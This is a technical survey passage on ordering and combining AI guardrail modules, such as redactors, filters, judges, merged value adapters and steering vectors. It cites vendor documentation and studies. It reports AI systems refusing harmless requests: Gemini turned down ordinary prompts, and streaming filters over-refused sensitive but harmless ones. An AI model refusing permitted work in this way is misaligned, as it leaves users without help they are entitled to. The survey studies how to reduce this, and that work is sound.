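Published thresholds can mislead too. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both probes and both surface filters to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions, but the middle-layer probe blocked at least 18 of the 100 matched prompts. A developer should measure each pᵢ on the product's own traffic before using it in the formula.

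These prompts resemble harmful ones by design, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The results also come from old models. A second test with Llama 2 could not show how refusals combine, because Llama 2 by itself refused half of the matched prompts and the stack refused all of them. The researchers tried only one order and warn that results from one order don't carry over to another.

### Redacting before or after a check

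A redactor changes the text that every later filter receives. Suppose a patient tells a hospital chatbot, "I am 12 years old. How many of these tablets can I take?" The hospital uses a filter to stop the chatbot from giving children a dose, and a redactor to mask ages. If the redactor runs first, the filter receives "I am {AGE}" and has no basis for blocking the answer, so the child may get the adult dose.

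Running the child-safety filter first solves this problem, but the filter then receives the patient's unredacted message. That may break the hospital's privacy rules if the filter runs on another company's servers. A developer can instead redact first but have the mask keep the one fact the filter needs, for example by writing {AGE UNDER 18}. The developer can also run the filter on the hospital's own computers before redaction and send only redacted text to outside services.

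Redacting first can also prevent over-refusal. If a filter blocks every answer that contains a phone number, running it first leaves the user with nothing, while masking the number first lets the rest of the answer through. Both orders protect the number, so here the redactor should usually go first.

The redactor also depends on earlier modules. Amazon Web Services' *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* advises developers to give its detector of personally identifiable information (PII) enough context, since the surrounding words may determine whether a string of digits is a secret key or a user ID. A brevity module that cuts "Maria's patient number is 4471902" to "4471902" could therefore make the redactor miss the number.

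An edit made after the last check reaches the user unchecked, as when a tone rewriter removes a warning that a fact checker has already approved. It is safest to finish all editing and then run every filter on the final text. A filter that needs details the redactor removes must also run before the redactor.

This arrangement still needs a plan for answers that fail the final check. If the system rewrites them, it has to check the new version too, which could lead to an endless loop. A fixed message such as "Please call the ward" avoids the loop, provided the developer has checked it in advance.

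### Published run orders

Companies that sell guardrail software order these steps differently. The data-platform company Cloudera fixes the order for its customers. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* has ten steps:

1. A keyword and pattern filter checks the question.
2. Presidio, a redaction tool, masks personal information.
3. The customer's own checks run.
4. A judge examines new results from any tools the model has used.
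5. Another judge examines the user's request.
6. The model writes its answer.
7. Presidio masks or unmasks personal information in the answer.
8. The customer's own code runs again.
9. A judge examines any request the model makes to use a tool.
10. A final judge examines answers written in ordinary language.

The redactor masks personal information before the judges evaluate either the question or the answer. Cloudera says it masks questions to prevent leaks when outside systems process the text. However, a judge can't use an age or name that the redactor has removed. The final judge runs after all the editing, as it should, but the customer's code at step 8 runs after the last redaction. If that code adds a patient's appointment details to the answer, no later step will mask them, though the final judge may still flag the answer.

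In agentgateway, software that sits between an application and its AI models, guards run on both questions and answers in the order the developer lists them, according to the product's *Multi-layered guardrails*. In its example, the system rejects questions that contain social security numbers, card numbers or email addresses, then sends the rest to outside checks. For answers, it masks social security and card numbers, then calls an outside safety check.

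WSO2, another maker of such gateways, runs policies from first to last on a question and from last to first on the answer, according to its *Guardrail execution order*. If a developer moved the list "redactor, judge" unchanged from agentgateway to WSO2, the judge would therefore read answers before the redactor had masked them.

WSO2 also divides its policies into two chains. The proxy chain holds rules for the whole organisation, and the provider chain holds rules for one supplier's model. A question passes through the proxy chain first, and an answer passes through it last. The organisation's rules therefore cover any change the provider chain makes to an answer, but not changes it makes to a question, which has already left the proxy chain.

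WSO2's documentation is inconsistent about policy order for streamed answers, which reach the user piece by piece. The text puts the proxy chain first, but the description of the accompanying diagram has the pieces passing through the policies in reverse. A developer can check the actual order with two test policies, one that appends "A" to each piece and one that appends "B".

NVIDIA also leaves the order to the developer, and its examples list masking after the checks. If the modules run in that order, the judges receive unredacted text, which is the opposite of Cloudera's choice.

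| Product | Who sets the order | Redaction and checks on an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudera | Cloudera | Redaction, then the final judge |
| agentgateway | The developer | Redaction first in the published example |
| WSO2 | The developer | Reverse of the listed order |
| NeMo Guardrails | The developer | Checks listed first in the published examples |

These companies' documents give no measurements comparing one order with another, so a developer should treat the published order as a starting point and test both orders on the age example or a similar one.

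### Checks that run in parallel

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, avoids part of the ordering problem by checking a question against all of the customer's policies at the same time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the guardrail blocks the question, the service discards the model call and sends the user a preset message. Otherwise, it checks the model's answer and may pass it, mask it or replace it with the preset message.

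Most of Bedrock's policies filter answers without rewriting them. Masking is available only for sensitive information, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so customers don't have to choose an order for several kinds of rewriter. If one policy masks a name and another finds dangerous advice in the same answer, the most restrictive outcome is to block the answer, and developers should test that the service does so.

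NVIDIA's newer engine for parallel checks is similarly limited. It supports built-in modules that look for unsafe content, off-topic questions and attempts to get around the model's rules. If the developer adds a custom module, the toolkit switches to its older engine and issues a warning. The developer can choose to get an error instead, which is safer for anyone who relies on the newer engine's speed. The older engine can also run modules in parallel, but the earlier caution about modules that alter the user's input still applies.

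Even a well-ordered stack may leave some text unchecked. Bedrock's sensitive-information filter doesn't check what a model passes to a tool or what the tool returns. If the hospital's chatbot sends a patient's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. Any logs the hospital keeps of its model calls also contain the original question, even when the guardrail masked it for the model.

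AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing. A stack's false-alarm rate could therefore change even if the developer changes nothing.

### One combined check at GOV.UK Chat

A developer can replace several judges with one that follows all their instructions. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, considered this in July 2024. Testers had found problems that the team didn't think better instructions to the chatbot would solve. The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares making a separate language model call for each guardrail with making a single call that covers them all.

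The team chose to check the guardrails in one call to GPT-4o after each answer, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. Separate calls would have been more flexible and made it clearer which guardrail the answer had triggered, but they would have cost more, taken longer and used more of the team's limited quota. Accuracy had been good in the team's tests, although the team recognised that a long, complicated instruction might fail. The user would see the same general message whichever rule the answer had broken.

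Combining the judges into a single call removes the run order between them but not the interference, since adding a rule to the instruction may change how the model applies the others. This interference is harder to detect when the model returns only one verdict, so it would help to ask for a separate verdict on each rule.

The team put off decisions about order and hierarchy, including which rule should take precedence. It flagged false alarms as a risk to monitor because they would make the chatbot less useful. It accepted missed problems for now because only a closed group would use the pilot.

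### What streaming makes impossible

Many chatbots show their answers while the model is still writing. A check that finishes after the whole answer has appeared can't protect a user who has already read it, as Alibaba's AAIG team points out in *PGuard* (2026). Developers must either have the system hold text back, as the monitors described earlier do, or accept that a user may see part of a bad answer.

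AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock. In the default mode, the service holds each piece of the answer until the guardrail has checked it. In the faster mode, it sends each piece at once and blocks only the pieces that follow a problem. The faster mode doesn't support masking, and a patient's name may already be on the screen by the time the filter finds it.

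Holding back one piece at a time isn't always enough. A phone number may start at the end of one piece and finish in the next, so neither contains the whole number. To catch such cases, NVIDIA's example checks 200 tokens at a time, including 50 from the previous piece. But it sends each piece to the user before checking it, so the overlap helps the filter recognise the number without preventing the user from seeing it.

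The size of the pieces also affects cost. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide to connecting Kong's gateway to Bedrock's guardrails, notes that smaller pieces allow quicker rejection but may require more calls. A 600-token answer needs 12 checks if split into 50-token pieces, or 3 if split into 200-token pieces.

More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless pieces, whatever their size, and its mistakes are independent. Twelve checks would stop 2.4% of harmless answers (1 − 0.998¹²), and three would stop 0.6%. The formula for five different filters also applies to one filter run repeatedly.

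A streaming filter must also judge a sentence before the sentence is finished, so it may stop at the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal on four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts. On average, a small filter that checked each token as it appeared over-refused 28.4% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a filter of the same size that read the prompt and the finished answer. A much larger streaming filter over-refused 11.4% of the time, so more capacity can make up for missing context.

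One way to reduce over-refusal is to add a second check that runs only when the streaming filter flags an answer. The second check predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole, and then decides whether to flag it too. The system blocks the answer only if both checks flag it. This lowered over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%. The second check runs in parallel with the first, so the answer can continue in the meantime.

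PGuard can run similarly, with a fast filter that scores every token and passes only suspicious text to a slower judge. Both designs block an answer only if both checks flag it, which avoids the rise in false alarms caused by the usual rule that any filter may block. But they give up some protection, because the second check may wrongly clear an answer that the first rightly flagged.

Streaming limits rewriters even more than filters. A tone rewriter that needs the complete answer can't start until the model has finished, and neither can a final check on the rewritten text. To stream such answers, a developer must either restrict the rewriter to one sentence at a time or drop it and ask the main model for a friendlier tone.

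### The Gemini image case

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Some pictures were historically inaccurate or offensive, and the chatbot refused some ordinary requests. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

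Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where variety was clearly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. Raghavan said a second cause was that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

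The first error fits the definition of interference used here if we treat the tuning as a value module. Tuning for variety made the pictures less accurate. One product could have satisfied both aims, so this was not a value conflict. Raghavan said the product should have shown a range of people when the user left the choice open and an accurate picture when the user asked for a particular kind of person.

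The second error is over-refusal. Raghavan's account doesn't establish that the two causes affected each other. The push for variety might have produced the same inaccurate pictures in a less cautious model, and the caution might have led to the same refusals without that push. Google would have had to test each change alone and both together to find out, and Raghavan gave no figures from such tests.

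The case also provides no evidence about run order. "Tuning" could mean further training, added instructions or automatic changes to the user's prompt, and Raghavan didn't specify which. The case is still a useful warning about testing, because a developer who measured only the variety of the pictures would have seen an improvement and missed the harm, which appeared in accuracy and refusals.

### Layered prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

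OpenAI was more explicit about the layers around its image generator. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published in October 2023, lists classifiers that reject prompts violating the company's policies, blocklists of forbidden text, and *prompt transformations*, in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's request.

According to UX Magazine, the rewriter made descriptions more detailed, removed the names of public figures and specified more varied people. ChatGPT could also repair prompts that seemed to break the rules by accident, but it blocked blatant violations, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*.

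Order can matter when a product uses both a blocklist and a prompt rewriter. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a famous singer on a beach, and the singer's name is on the blocklist. If the blocklist runs first, the user gets a refusal. If the rewriter runs first, it replaces the name with "a singer", the blocklist finds nothing to block, and the user gets a picture of someone else. Both orders keep the singer out of the picture, but the second may change the request without telling the user.

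Rewriting prompts to show more varied people carries the same risk as Google's tuning, since it may change a detail the user specified. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers who used DALL·E 3 through Azure couldn't turn the rewriting off or customise it. But they received the revised prompt along with the image, so they could compare it with the original and see whether a wrong detail came from the rewriter or the image model. Because the rewriting was partly random, a developer had to repeat each prompt several times before concluding that the rewriter left it intact.

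## Merging adapters trained for different values

A developer with one adapter for honesty and another for harmlessness can merge both into the model's weights before anyone uses it, so the modules don't have to run one after another when a user asks a question. Order can still matter if the developer merges the adapters one at a time.

### Task vectors

A *task vector*, written τᵢ for value i, is the change that training makes to a model's weights. For a LoRA adapter, it is the product BA. *Task arithmetic* is the name for the simple kind of merging described earlier, which adds the task vectors to the base model's weights θ₀ at a chosen strength λ:

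θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Merging adapters by adding them gives the same result in any order, provided the developer trained them all on the same base model. If the developer trained the second adapter on a model that already contained the first, the second adapter's task vector depends on which came first.

The adapters can still interfere. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, Xia (2026) used task arithmetic to merge eight copies of an image model, each trained to recognise a different kind of picture. Raising the merging strength, λ, from 0.2 to 0.5 improved accuracy on house numbers from 83.0% to 89.4%, but cut accuracy on scenes from 68.3% to 28.3%. No single strength suited every task, and reordering the sum could not have helped.

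### How merging in pairs brings order back

Some tools merge only two models at a time. Averaging A with B, and then averaging the result with C, gives

((A + B)/2 + C)/2 = A/4 + B/4 + C/2

If models A and B are averaged and the result is then averaged with C, C counts as much as A and B together. With five models merged this way, the weights are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in merge order. A safety adapter would keep a sixteenth of its strength if merged first and half if merged last.

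For a plain average, the developer can remove the order effect by giving the second model merged a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on. Each merge then scales down the earlier models by just enough to leave all the models with equal weight.

*TIES merging*, a method from 2023, is harder to repair because it discards some of the updates. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
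2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining updates and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the updates that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

Take a single weight and leave out the trimming. Suppose an honesty adapter changes this weight by a = +0.5, a warmth adapter by b = −0.3 and a harmlessness adapter by c = −0.6. Merged together, they add up to −0.4, so the elected sign is negative. TIES ignores a and averages b and c, which gives −0.45. Merging in pairs can give something quite different:

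| Order | After the first merge | Final update |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | – | −0.45 |
| a and b, then c | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| b and c, then a | −0.45 | +0.5 |
| a and c, then b | −0.6 | −0.45 |

In the third row, even the sign is different. The updates b and c add up to −0.9, which would outvote a, but the first merge replaces them with their average, −0.45, and a narrowly wins the second vote. In the second row, b is dropped after losing the first vote, even though it has the same sign as the final result.

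Some versions of TIES add the agreeing updates instead of averaging them. *Benchmarking Data-Free Continual Model Merging for Whole-Slide Image Survival Analysis* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) used this version. In the example, adding gives −0.9 for the joint merge and for two of the three orders. Merging a and b first still gives −0.6, because that first merge drops b, as before.

Tran and colleagues also avoided the problem by rerunning TIES on all the original task vectors whenever a new model arrived, instead of merging the new one into the previous result. Adapters are small files, so a developer can usually keep them all.

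### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on values, because they compared merging with training one model on mixed data. They sorted ten sets of preference data into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each group, then merged all five copies at once, so there was no merge order to affect the result. Training changed all of each copy's weights, so they were merging full models rather than low-rank adapters. They repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B.

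The copies had side effects even before merging. On Mistral, training for harmlessness lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0. Training for honesty raised the honesty score to 65.2 but lowered the OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 60.8, which means the model refused more harmless requests.

These are some of the results on Llama-3:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
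|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

The overall gain is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness is the mean of the safety and OR-Bench scores, but the score printed for the best data mixture is higher. With the correct mean, the mixture's overall gain falls to about 9%.

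RESM, Yang and colleagues' own method, performed best. About three quarters of its overall gain came from harmlessness, and all of the harmlessness gain came from OR-Bench, where the merged model was much less likely to refuse harmless requests. Its safety score fell slightly.

RESM handles conflicts by splitting each model's update to a layer into separate directions, then making different models' directions perpendicular. An earlier method, TSVM, did the same and gained 13.0%. RESM also gives more weight to models with a larger share of unusually big changes, because small changes are assumed to be mostly noise, and keeps more directions in layers where most weights barely changed. These two refinements raised the gain by only two points, so most of the benefit came from separating the directions.

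Merging looked less impressive on Mistral. RESM gained 3.4%, and the best data mixture gained 1.5%. All 13 merged models scored lower on honesty than all three data mixtures, although the best merge was only 0.1 points behind the worst mixture. A plain average gained almost nothing. TIES did slightly better than the plain average on Mistral but worse on Llama-3, so a developer can't assume that a method will keep its ranking on another model.

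### Choosing between adapters for each question

A merged model uses the same mix of adapters for every question. The alternative is to keep the adapters separate and use a *router*, a small trained component, to set how much each one contributes.

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, built a system of this kind called TrinityX. They trained one low-rank module, or *expert*, for each of the three values. They chose not to add these to the base model because they expected the experts to interfere. At each feed-forward layer, one of the main building blocks of a language model, the router reads the current activations and gives each expert i a probability πᵢ. The layer's combined output is

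y = Σ πᵢ · γᵢ · yᵢ

where yᵢ is the expert's output and γᵢ is a fixed weight for its value. All three experts receive the same activations, so they have no order.

Training adds two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in the router's choices. The other is supposed to keep several experts in use, but the printed formula penalises an even spread of probabilities, which would push the router toward a single expert.

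A year later, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, presented a second system, AlignX. It scores how well each expert suits the question and blends the experts' outputs accordingly. The score is

0.6 × fractal dimension + 0.4 × coherence

*Fractal dimension* is log N / log(1/ε), where N is the number of clusters in the expert's activation pattern and ε is the resolution, set to 0.05. A pattern with 20 clusters has dimension 1, and one with 400 has dimension 2. Coherence measures how similar the activations within each cluster are. It isn't obvious why these measures should show which expert suits a question, and using both raised the average result only from 47.5 to 48.6.

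Both systems used Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. The comparison is with H³Fusion, an earlier system that also combines separately trained models:

| System | Helpfulness: win rate | Unsafe answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion | 80.0% | 28.8% | 41.7% |
| TrinityX | 96.8% | 30.0% | 98.7% |
| AlignX | 91.2% | 29.4% | 91.1% |

Routing improved helpfulness and honesty without making the answers safer. Without its last training stage, TrinityX gave unsafe answers 22.9% of the time and scored 78.4% on honesty. Adding that stage raised honesty to 98.7% but also raised unsafe answers to 30.0%, so keeping the experts separate did not remove the interference.

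The honesty figures also need careful interpretation, since the experts trained on half of the TruthfulQA benchmark and the test used the other half. TrinityX scored 66.1% for honesty on a different test, HoneSet. Kashyap and colleagues wrote that their task vectors improved every measure, but their table shows a higher average without them, 50.5 versus 48.8.

AlignX's headline gain of 171.5% in win rate comes from two early versions, between which the rate rose from 13.8% to 37.5%. Between the complete systems, it rose from 80.0% to 91.2%. AlignX scored below TrinityX on helpfulness and honesty and was only slightly safer. Neither paper includes a result labelled as a plain merge of the same three experts, so these results don't show whether routing is better than merging.

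Routing also costs more than merging, because the operator has to store the experts and run the router for every answer.

### A learned merge order

The largest reported effects of order come from models trained for different skills. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how well a merge will work before anyone carries it out. They used 7-billion-parameter language models specialised in code, maths, multilingual questions or retrieval.

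Each step merges the result so far with the next model, giving both equal weight. The step can use a plain average, TIES or SLERP, which follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. Three models can go in six orders, with nine ways to choose the methods for the two steps, which makes 54 plans. Four models give 648 plans. Half of the plans are duplicates because swapping the first two models gives the same result, but testing the rest would still take a long time.

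SimMerge compares the weights of each pair of models, along with their predictions, activations and attention patterns on a small set of prompts. Its network learned from 240 two-model merges which of these similarities go with a good result, and uses this to choose a plan for merging three or four models.

Bolton and colleagues measured how much of the gap between two baselines a merged model closed:

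gap closed = 100 × (merged − others) / (specialist − others)

Here "specialist" is the score of the model trained for the task, and "others" is the average score of the other models in the merge. In three-model merges, SimMerge's order closed more of the gap between these scores than a random order did, by 47 points on code, 21 on retrieval, 16 on maths and 11 on multilingual questions.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of order itself. When three models are merged one at a time by plain averaging, the last gets half the weight and each of the first two gets a quarter. A specialist in a random position gets a third on average, while an order that always puts it last gives it half. Since the score covers only the specialist's task, some of the gain may come from this extra weight. A developer who uses plain averages could get the same result by setting the weights directly.

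The random orders were also at a disadvantage because Bolton and colleagues shuffled the models but kept the sequence of merging methods that SimMerge had chosen. SimMerge had picked each method for a particular pair, so a shuffled order could apply TIES, for example, to a pair better suited to a plain average. The choice of method matters a great deal. In two-model merges, TIES closed 83.3% of the gap on maths, but on multilingual questions it scored below the other model, by 10.2% of the gap.

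A tool like this would need a different target for values, because the merged model has to keep honesty, harmlessness and warmth. A merge order that gives the honesty adapter half the weight leaves only half for the other two adapters to share.

### Removing shared directions

Xia's own method tries to prevent adapters from changing the model's response to the same inputs. A weight matrix multiplies a list of activations, and a task vector changes the response more along some input directions than others. For each task vector, the method finds the r directions along which it changes the response most. *Joint null-space projection* then removes from each task vector anything that acts along the other tasks' main directions, and adds up what remains:

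θ = θ₀ + Σ τᵢ(I − Pᵢ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Pᵢ projects onto the main directions of every task except i. Those other tasks are the same in any order, so order has no effect.

A sequential version removes from each new task vector only the main directions of the tasks already merged. The first vector is unchanged, while the last is filtered against all the others, so swapping two tasks changes the result.

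An invented example with one row of weights and two inputs shows the difference. A safety adapter changes the row by (2, 0) and a warmth adapter changes it by (3, 4). With r = 1, the safety adapter's main direction is (1, 0) and the warmth adapter's is (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the merged adapters' total effect along each direction.

| Merge | Along safety's direction | Along warmth's direction |
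|---|---|---|
| That adapter alone | 2 | 5 |
| Plain sum | 5 | 6.2 |
| Sequential, safety first | 2 | 4.4 |
| Sequential, warmth first | 4.28 | 5 |
| Joint | 1.28 | 3.2 |

In the sequential version, the first adapter keeps exactly the effect it had alone, while the effect along the other adapter's direction changes. The joint version treats both adapters alike, but each keeps only 64% of its effect.

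On the eight image tasks, with r = 8, the joint version reached an average accuracy of 88.03% and the sequential version 69.64%. The sequential merge scored 99.6% on the first task, handwritten digits, but only 36.1% on the last, scenes, where the joint merge scored 71.4%. The scene model's own update was identical in both merges, because both versions had filtered it against all seven other tasks. The loss must have come from the earlier tasks, whose updates still acted along directions the scene model used.

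Xia tested only one sequential order, so the 18-point gap is between two methods, not two orders. Position is also confounded with difficulty, since the digits have 10 classes and the scenes have 397. Merging the same models in reverse would have helped separate the effects of position and difficulty.

Joint projection did badly on language models, scoring 31.43 to task arithmetic's 59.70 when Xia merged eight copies of RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Part of the gap arose because joint projection adds its filtered updates at full strength, while task arithmetic scaled its updates by λ = 0.2. At full strength, task arithmetic scored only 39.76. Even so, a developer who merges value adapters for a chatbot has no reason to expect the gains Xia found with images.

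### Checking the adapters first

A merged model may perform poorly for reasons unrelated to merging. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added together four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. At full strength, the merge lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. At half strength (λ = 0.5), accuracy was 70.5% on GSM8K and 56.1% on HumanEval.

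The damage had looked much worse with an earlier set of adapters. An online library listed one of them as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its maker had trained it on Llama 3. Another made changes too small to have any effect. When these two replaced the code and medical adapters, the maths score fell by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 in a rerun of the sound set. Nearly all the extra damage came from the mislabelled adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters cut the maths score to 38.1%, while adding the other changed the score by only 0.3 points.

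Aharon and colleagues recommend two checks before any merge:

- The adapter's settings file must name exactly the base model the developer is using.
- The total size of its update, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, must be above 1.0. The sound adapters ranged from 1.1 to 16.6, and the near-empty one measured 0.02.

Trying the adapter on a few prompts can't replace the first check, because on ten short prompts the adapter for the wrong model changed the predictions no more than some of the sound adapters did. Only 6 of 80 adapters sampled from search results for two base models passed both checks. Many of the rest would work on the model version they were trained for, so the finding is mainly a warning about relying on search results.

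An adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful, so the developer should also test each one alone. On GSM8K, the maths adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general one by 5.3 and the code one by 2.2, while the medical one raised it by 1.6. These effects add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss when all four were merged, so the interaction contrast is close to zero. The adapters' own side effects account for the damage to maths, and there is no sign that merging made them worse, although each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

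With two adapters on a Mistral model, the separate effects add up to a loss of 10.4 points, but the merged model lost only 5.1. A developer who looked only at the merged score would have wrongly blamed the merge for that loss.

Aharon and colleagues used a plain sum, which is the same in any order, so these results are about adapter quality. But if a developer merges adapters one at a time and the score collapses at the third step, they should check the third adapter before trying another order.

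### Why order matters in some merges and not others

Tran and colleagues' benchmark shows much smaller differences. They merged four models that predict cancer patients' survival from tissue images, each trained on a different cancer, using six merging methods and three merge orders. The score was the share of patient pairs that the model ranked correctly by risk, so guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the three orders, all six methods scored between 0.644 and 0.654. Later merges also did little to lower the scores for cancers merged earlier, which ended at most 0.016 below their best on average.

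Three of the six methods could not have shown an order effect in the final model, because plain averaging gave every model equal weight, task arithmetic added the task vectors, and TIES merged all the original models afresh each time. SimMerge's sequences, by contrast, gave the last model extra weight and could discard updates along the way.

The other three methods do depend on order. One of them, NUFILT, uses the same kind of filter as Xia's sequential version, yet it had the highest average score of the six. Unlike Xia's version, it also learns a correction meant to preserve both the old and the new updates, which may prevent the damage. The tasks were also more alike, since Tran and colleagues' models all predicted survival, whereas Xia's tasks ranged from handwritten digits to satellite photographs. The benchmark also had half as many models, which left fewer chances for conflict.

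The survival scores may also be too noisy to reveal a small effect. They varied by about 0.02 between groups of patients, twice the difference between the best and worst methods.

None of these studies merged adapters for honesty, harmlessness and warmth in different orders, so the size of the order effect for values is unknown. A developer can mostly avoid order effects by keeping every adapter and merging them all at once into the same base model. If a tool accepts only two models at a time, three adapters can be merged in only three distinct orders, which are quick to test. Each value needs its own score in that test, because the order that scores best on honesty may be the one that gave the honesty adapter half the weight.

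## Steering several traits inside the model at once

Steering vectors change an answer while the model is writing it, so no module has to edit another's finished text. To make a warmth vector, for example, a developer takes pairs of warm and cold answers and averages the difference between the model's activations on them. If both answers in each pair respond to the same question, the topic largely cancels out and leaves the warmth. The developer then multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds it to the model's activations at a chosen layer.

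Developers have to search for a good layer and strength α. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tried two layers with strengths from 1 to 5, refined the best setting in steps of 0.1, and kept the one that brought out the trait most while the text stayed coherent. Too much strength makes the text repetitive or garbled, which limits how many vectors a developer can add.

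### Adding vectors at one layer

The order in which vectors are added at the same layer doesn't matter, because their sum is the same. How much they interfere depends on the angle between them. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, adding a units of the first and b units of the second moves the activations a + bc units along the first and b + ac units along the second.

Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the concise and expert tones. At that cosine, adding four units of each leaves 2.2 units along either direction, the same 55% as before. To get the full four units along both, the developer would have to add 4/0.55 = 7.3 units of each. That would lengthen the total push from 4.2 to 7.6 units and make garbled text more likely.

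Vectors can also reinforce each other. The vectors for casual and empathetic tone had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so adding four units of each moves the activations 5.8 units along each vector's direction, and the answer may sound overdone.

Adding vectors without first scaling them to the same length is riskier. Among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, one vector was up to 2.8 times as long as another at the same layer, and different traits had the longest vector at different layers. If two vectors with a cosine of −0.45 differed that much in length, adding them would steer the model away from the shorter vector's trait, since 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26.

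### How order comes back

Order matters again when vectors enter at different layers. The model always computes its layers from first to last, so a vector at layer 10 acts before one at layer 20, whichever the operator switched on first. But the developer can choose which trait gets the earlier layer. Let g(h) be what the layers in between add to activations h, and suppose for simplicity that each trait has the same vector at both layers:

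a early, b late: h + a + g(h + a) + b

b early, a late: h + b + g(h + b) + a

The results differ by g(h + a) − g(h + b), so they match only if the layers in between respond the same way to both vectors.

Order also matters when a developer removes one direction and adds a vector that has a component along it. Removing a direction means setting the activations' component along it to zero. In an invented example, the activations start at (4, 1), where the first coordinate measures flattery and the second measures friendliness. The warmth vector is (2, 3), because the warm answers used to derive it also flattered the user. Removing flattery and then adding the warmth vector gives (2, 4), so some flattery returns. Adding the vector first and then removing flattery gives (0, 4).

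| Order | After the first step | Final activations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flattery, then add warmth | (0, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Add warmth, then remove flattery | (6, 4) | (0, 4) |

Adding warmth last puts 2 units of flattery back. Removing flattery last leaves none, but it also reduces the warmth vector's push along its own direction to 69% of its original size. In general, the two results differ by the part of the added vector that lies along the removed direction, so order matters unless the two are perpendicular.

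When a method removes a direction at every layer, the removal largely acts as the last edit. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method. If a developer added the warmth vector at layer 16, the removal at layer 17 would take out the flattery that vector added.

### Combining two or more writing styles

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors* tested pairs of vectors on two open-weight models. Each vector controlled a writing style, such as sarcasm, rhyme or a formal tone, and the researchers chose its layer and strength separately before pairing it with another. Another model scored the resulting text from 0 to 100 for trait expression and coherence, and the researchers treated text that scored below 75 on coherence as partly incoherent.

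| How the vectors were combined | Drop in trait score, Qwen | Drop in trait score, Llama | Coherence, Qwen | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed from the second vector | 28.5 | 15.7 | 36.8 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | 26.6 | 18.9 | 40.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of the vectors at their chosen strengths | 29.9 | 19.9 | 47.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 25.7 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
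| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, or 22% to 52% of the score the vectors reached alone. With four styles combined, most methods no longer expressed them at all.

Part of the loss comes from dilution. At layer 20 in Llama, the researchers gave the average of the vectors a total strength of 8, so each of two vectors got 4 and each of four would get 2. That could also explain why the text became more coherent as they added vectors. Vectors at separate layers kept their full strength, but the traits still weakened and the text became much less coherent, so dilution can't explain those results.

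Removing the overlap between two vectors makes their order matter again, because it changes only the second vector. If the vectors had a cosine of −0.45 and four units of each were added, the first would keep all four units along its direction, but the second would get only 1.4 instead of the 2.2 from a plain sum. Swapping the vectors would swap these results. The study does not compare the two orders.

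### When separate layers worked

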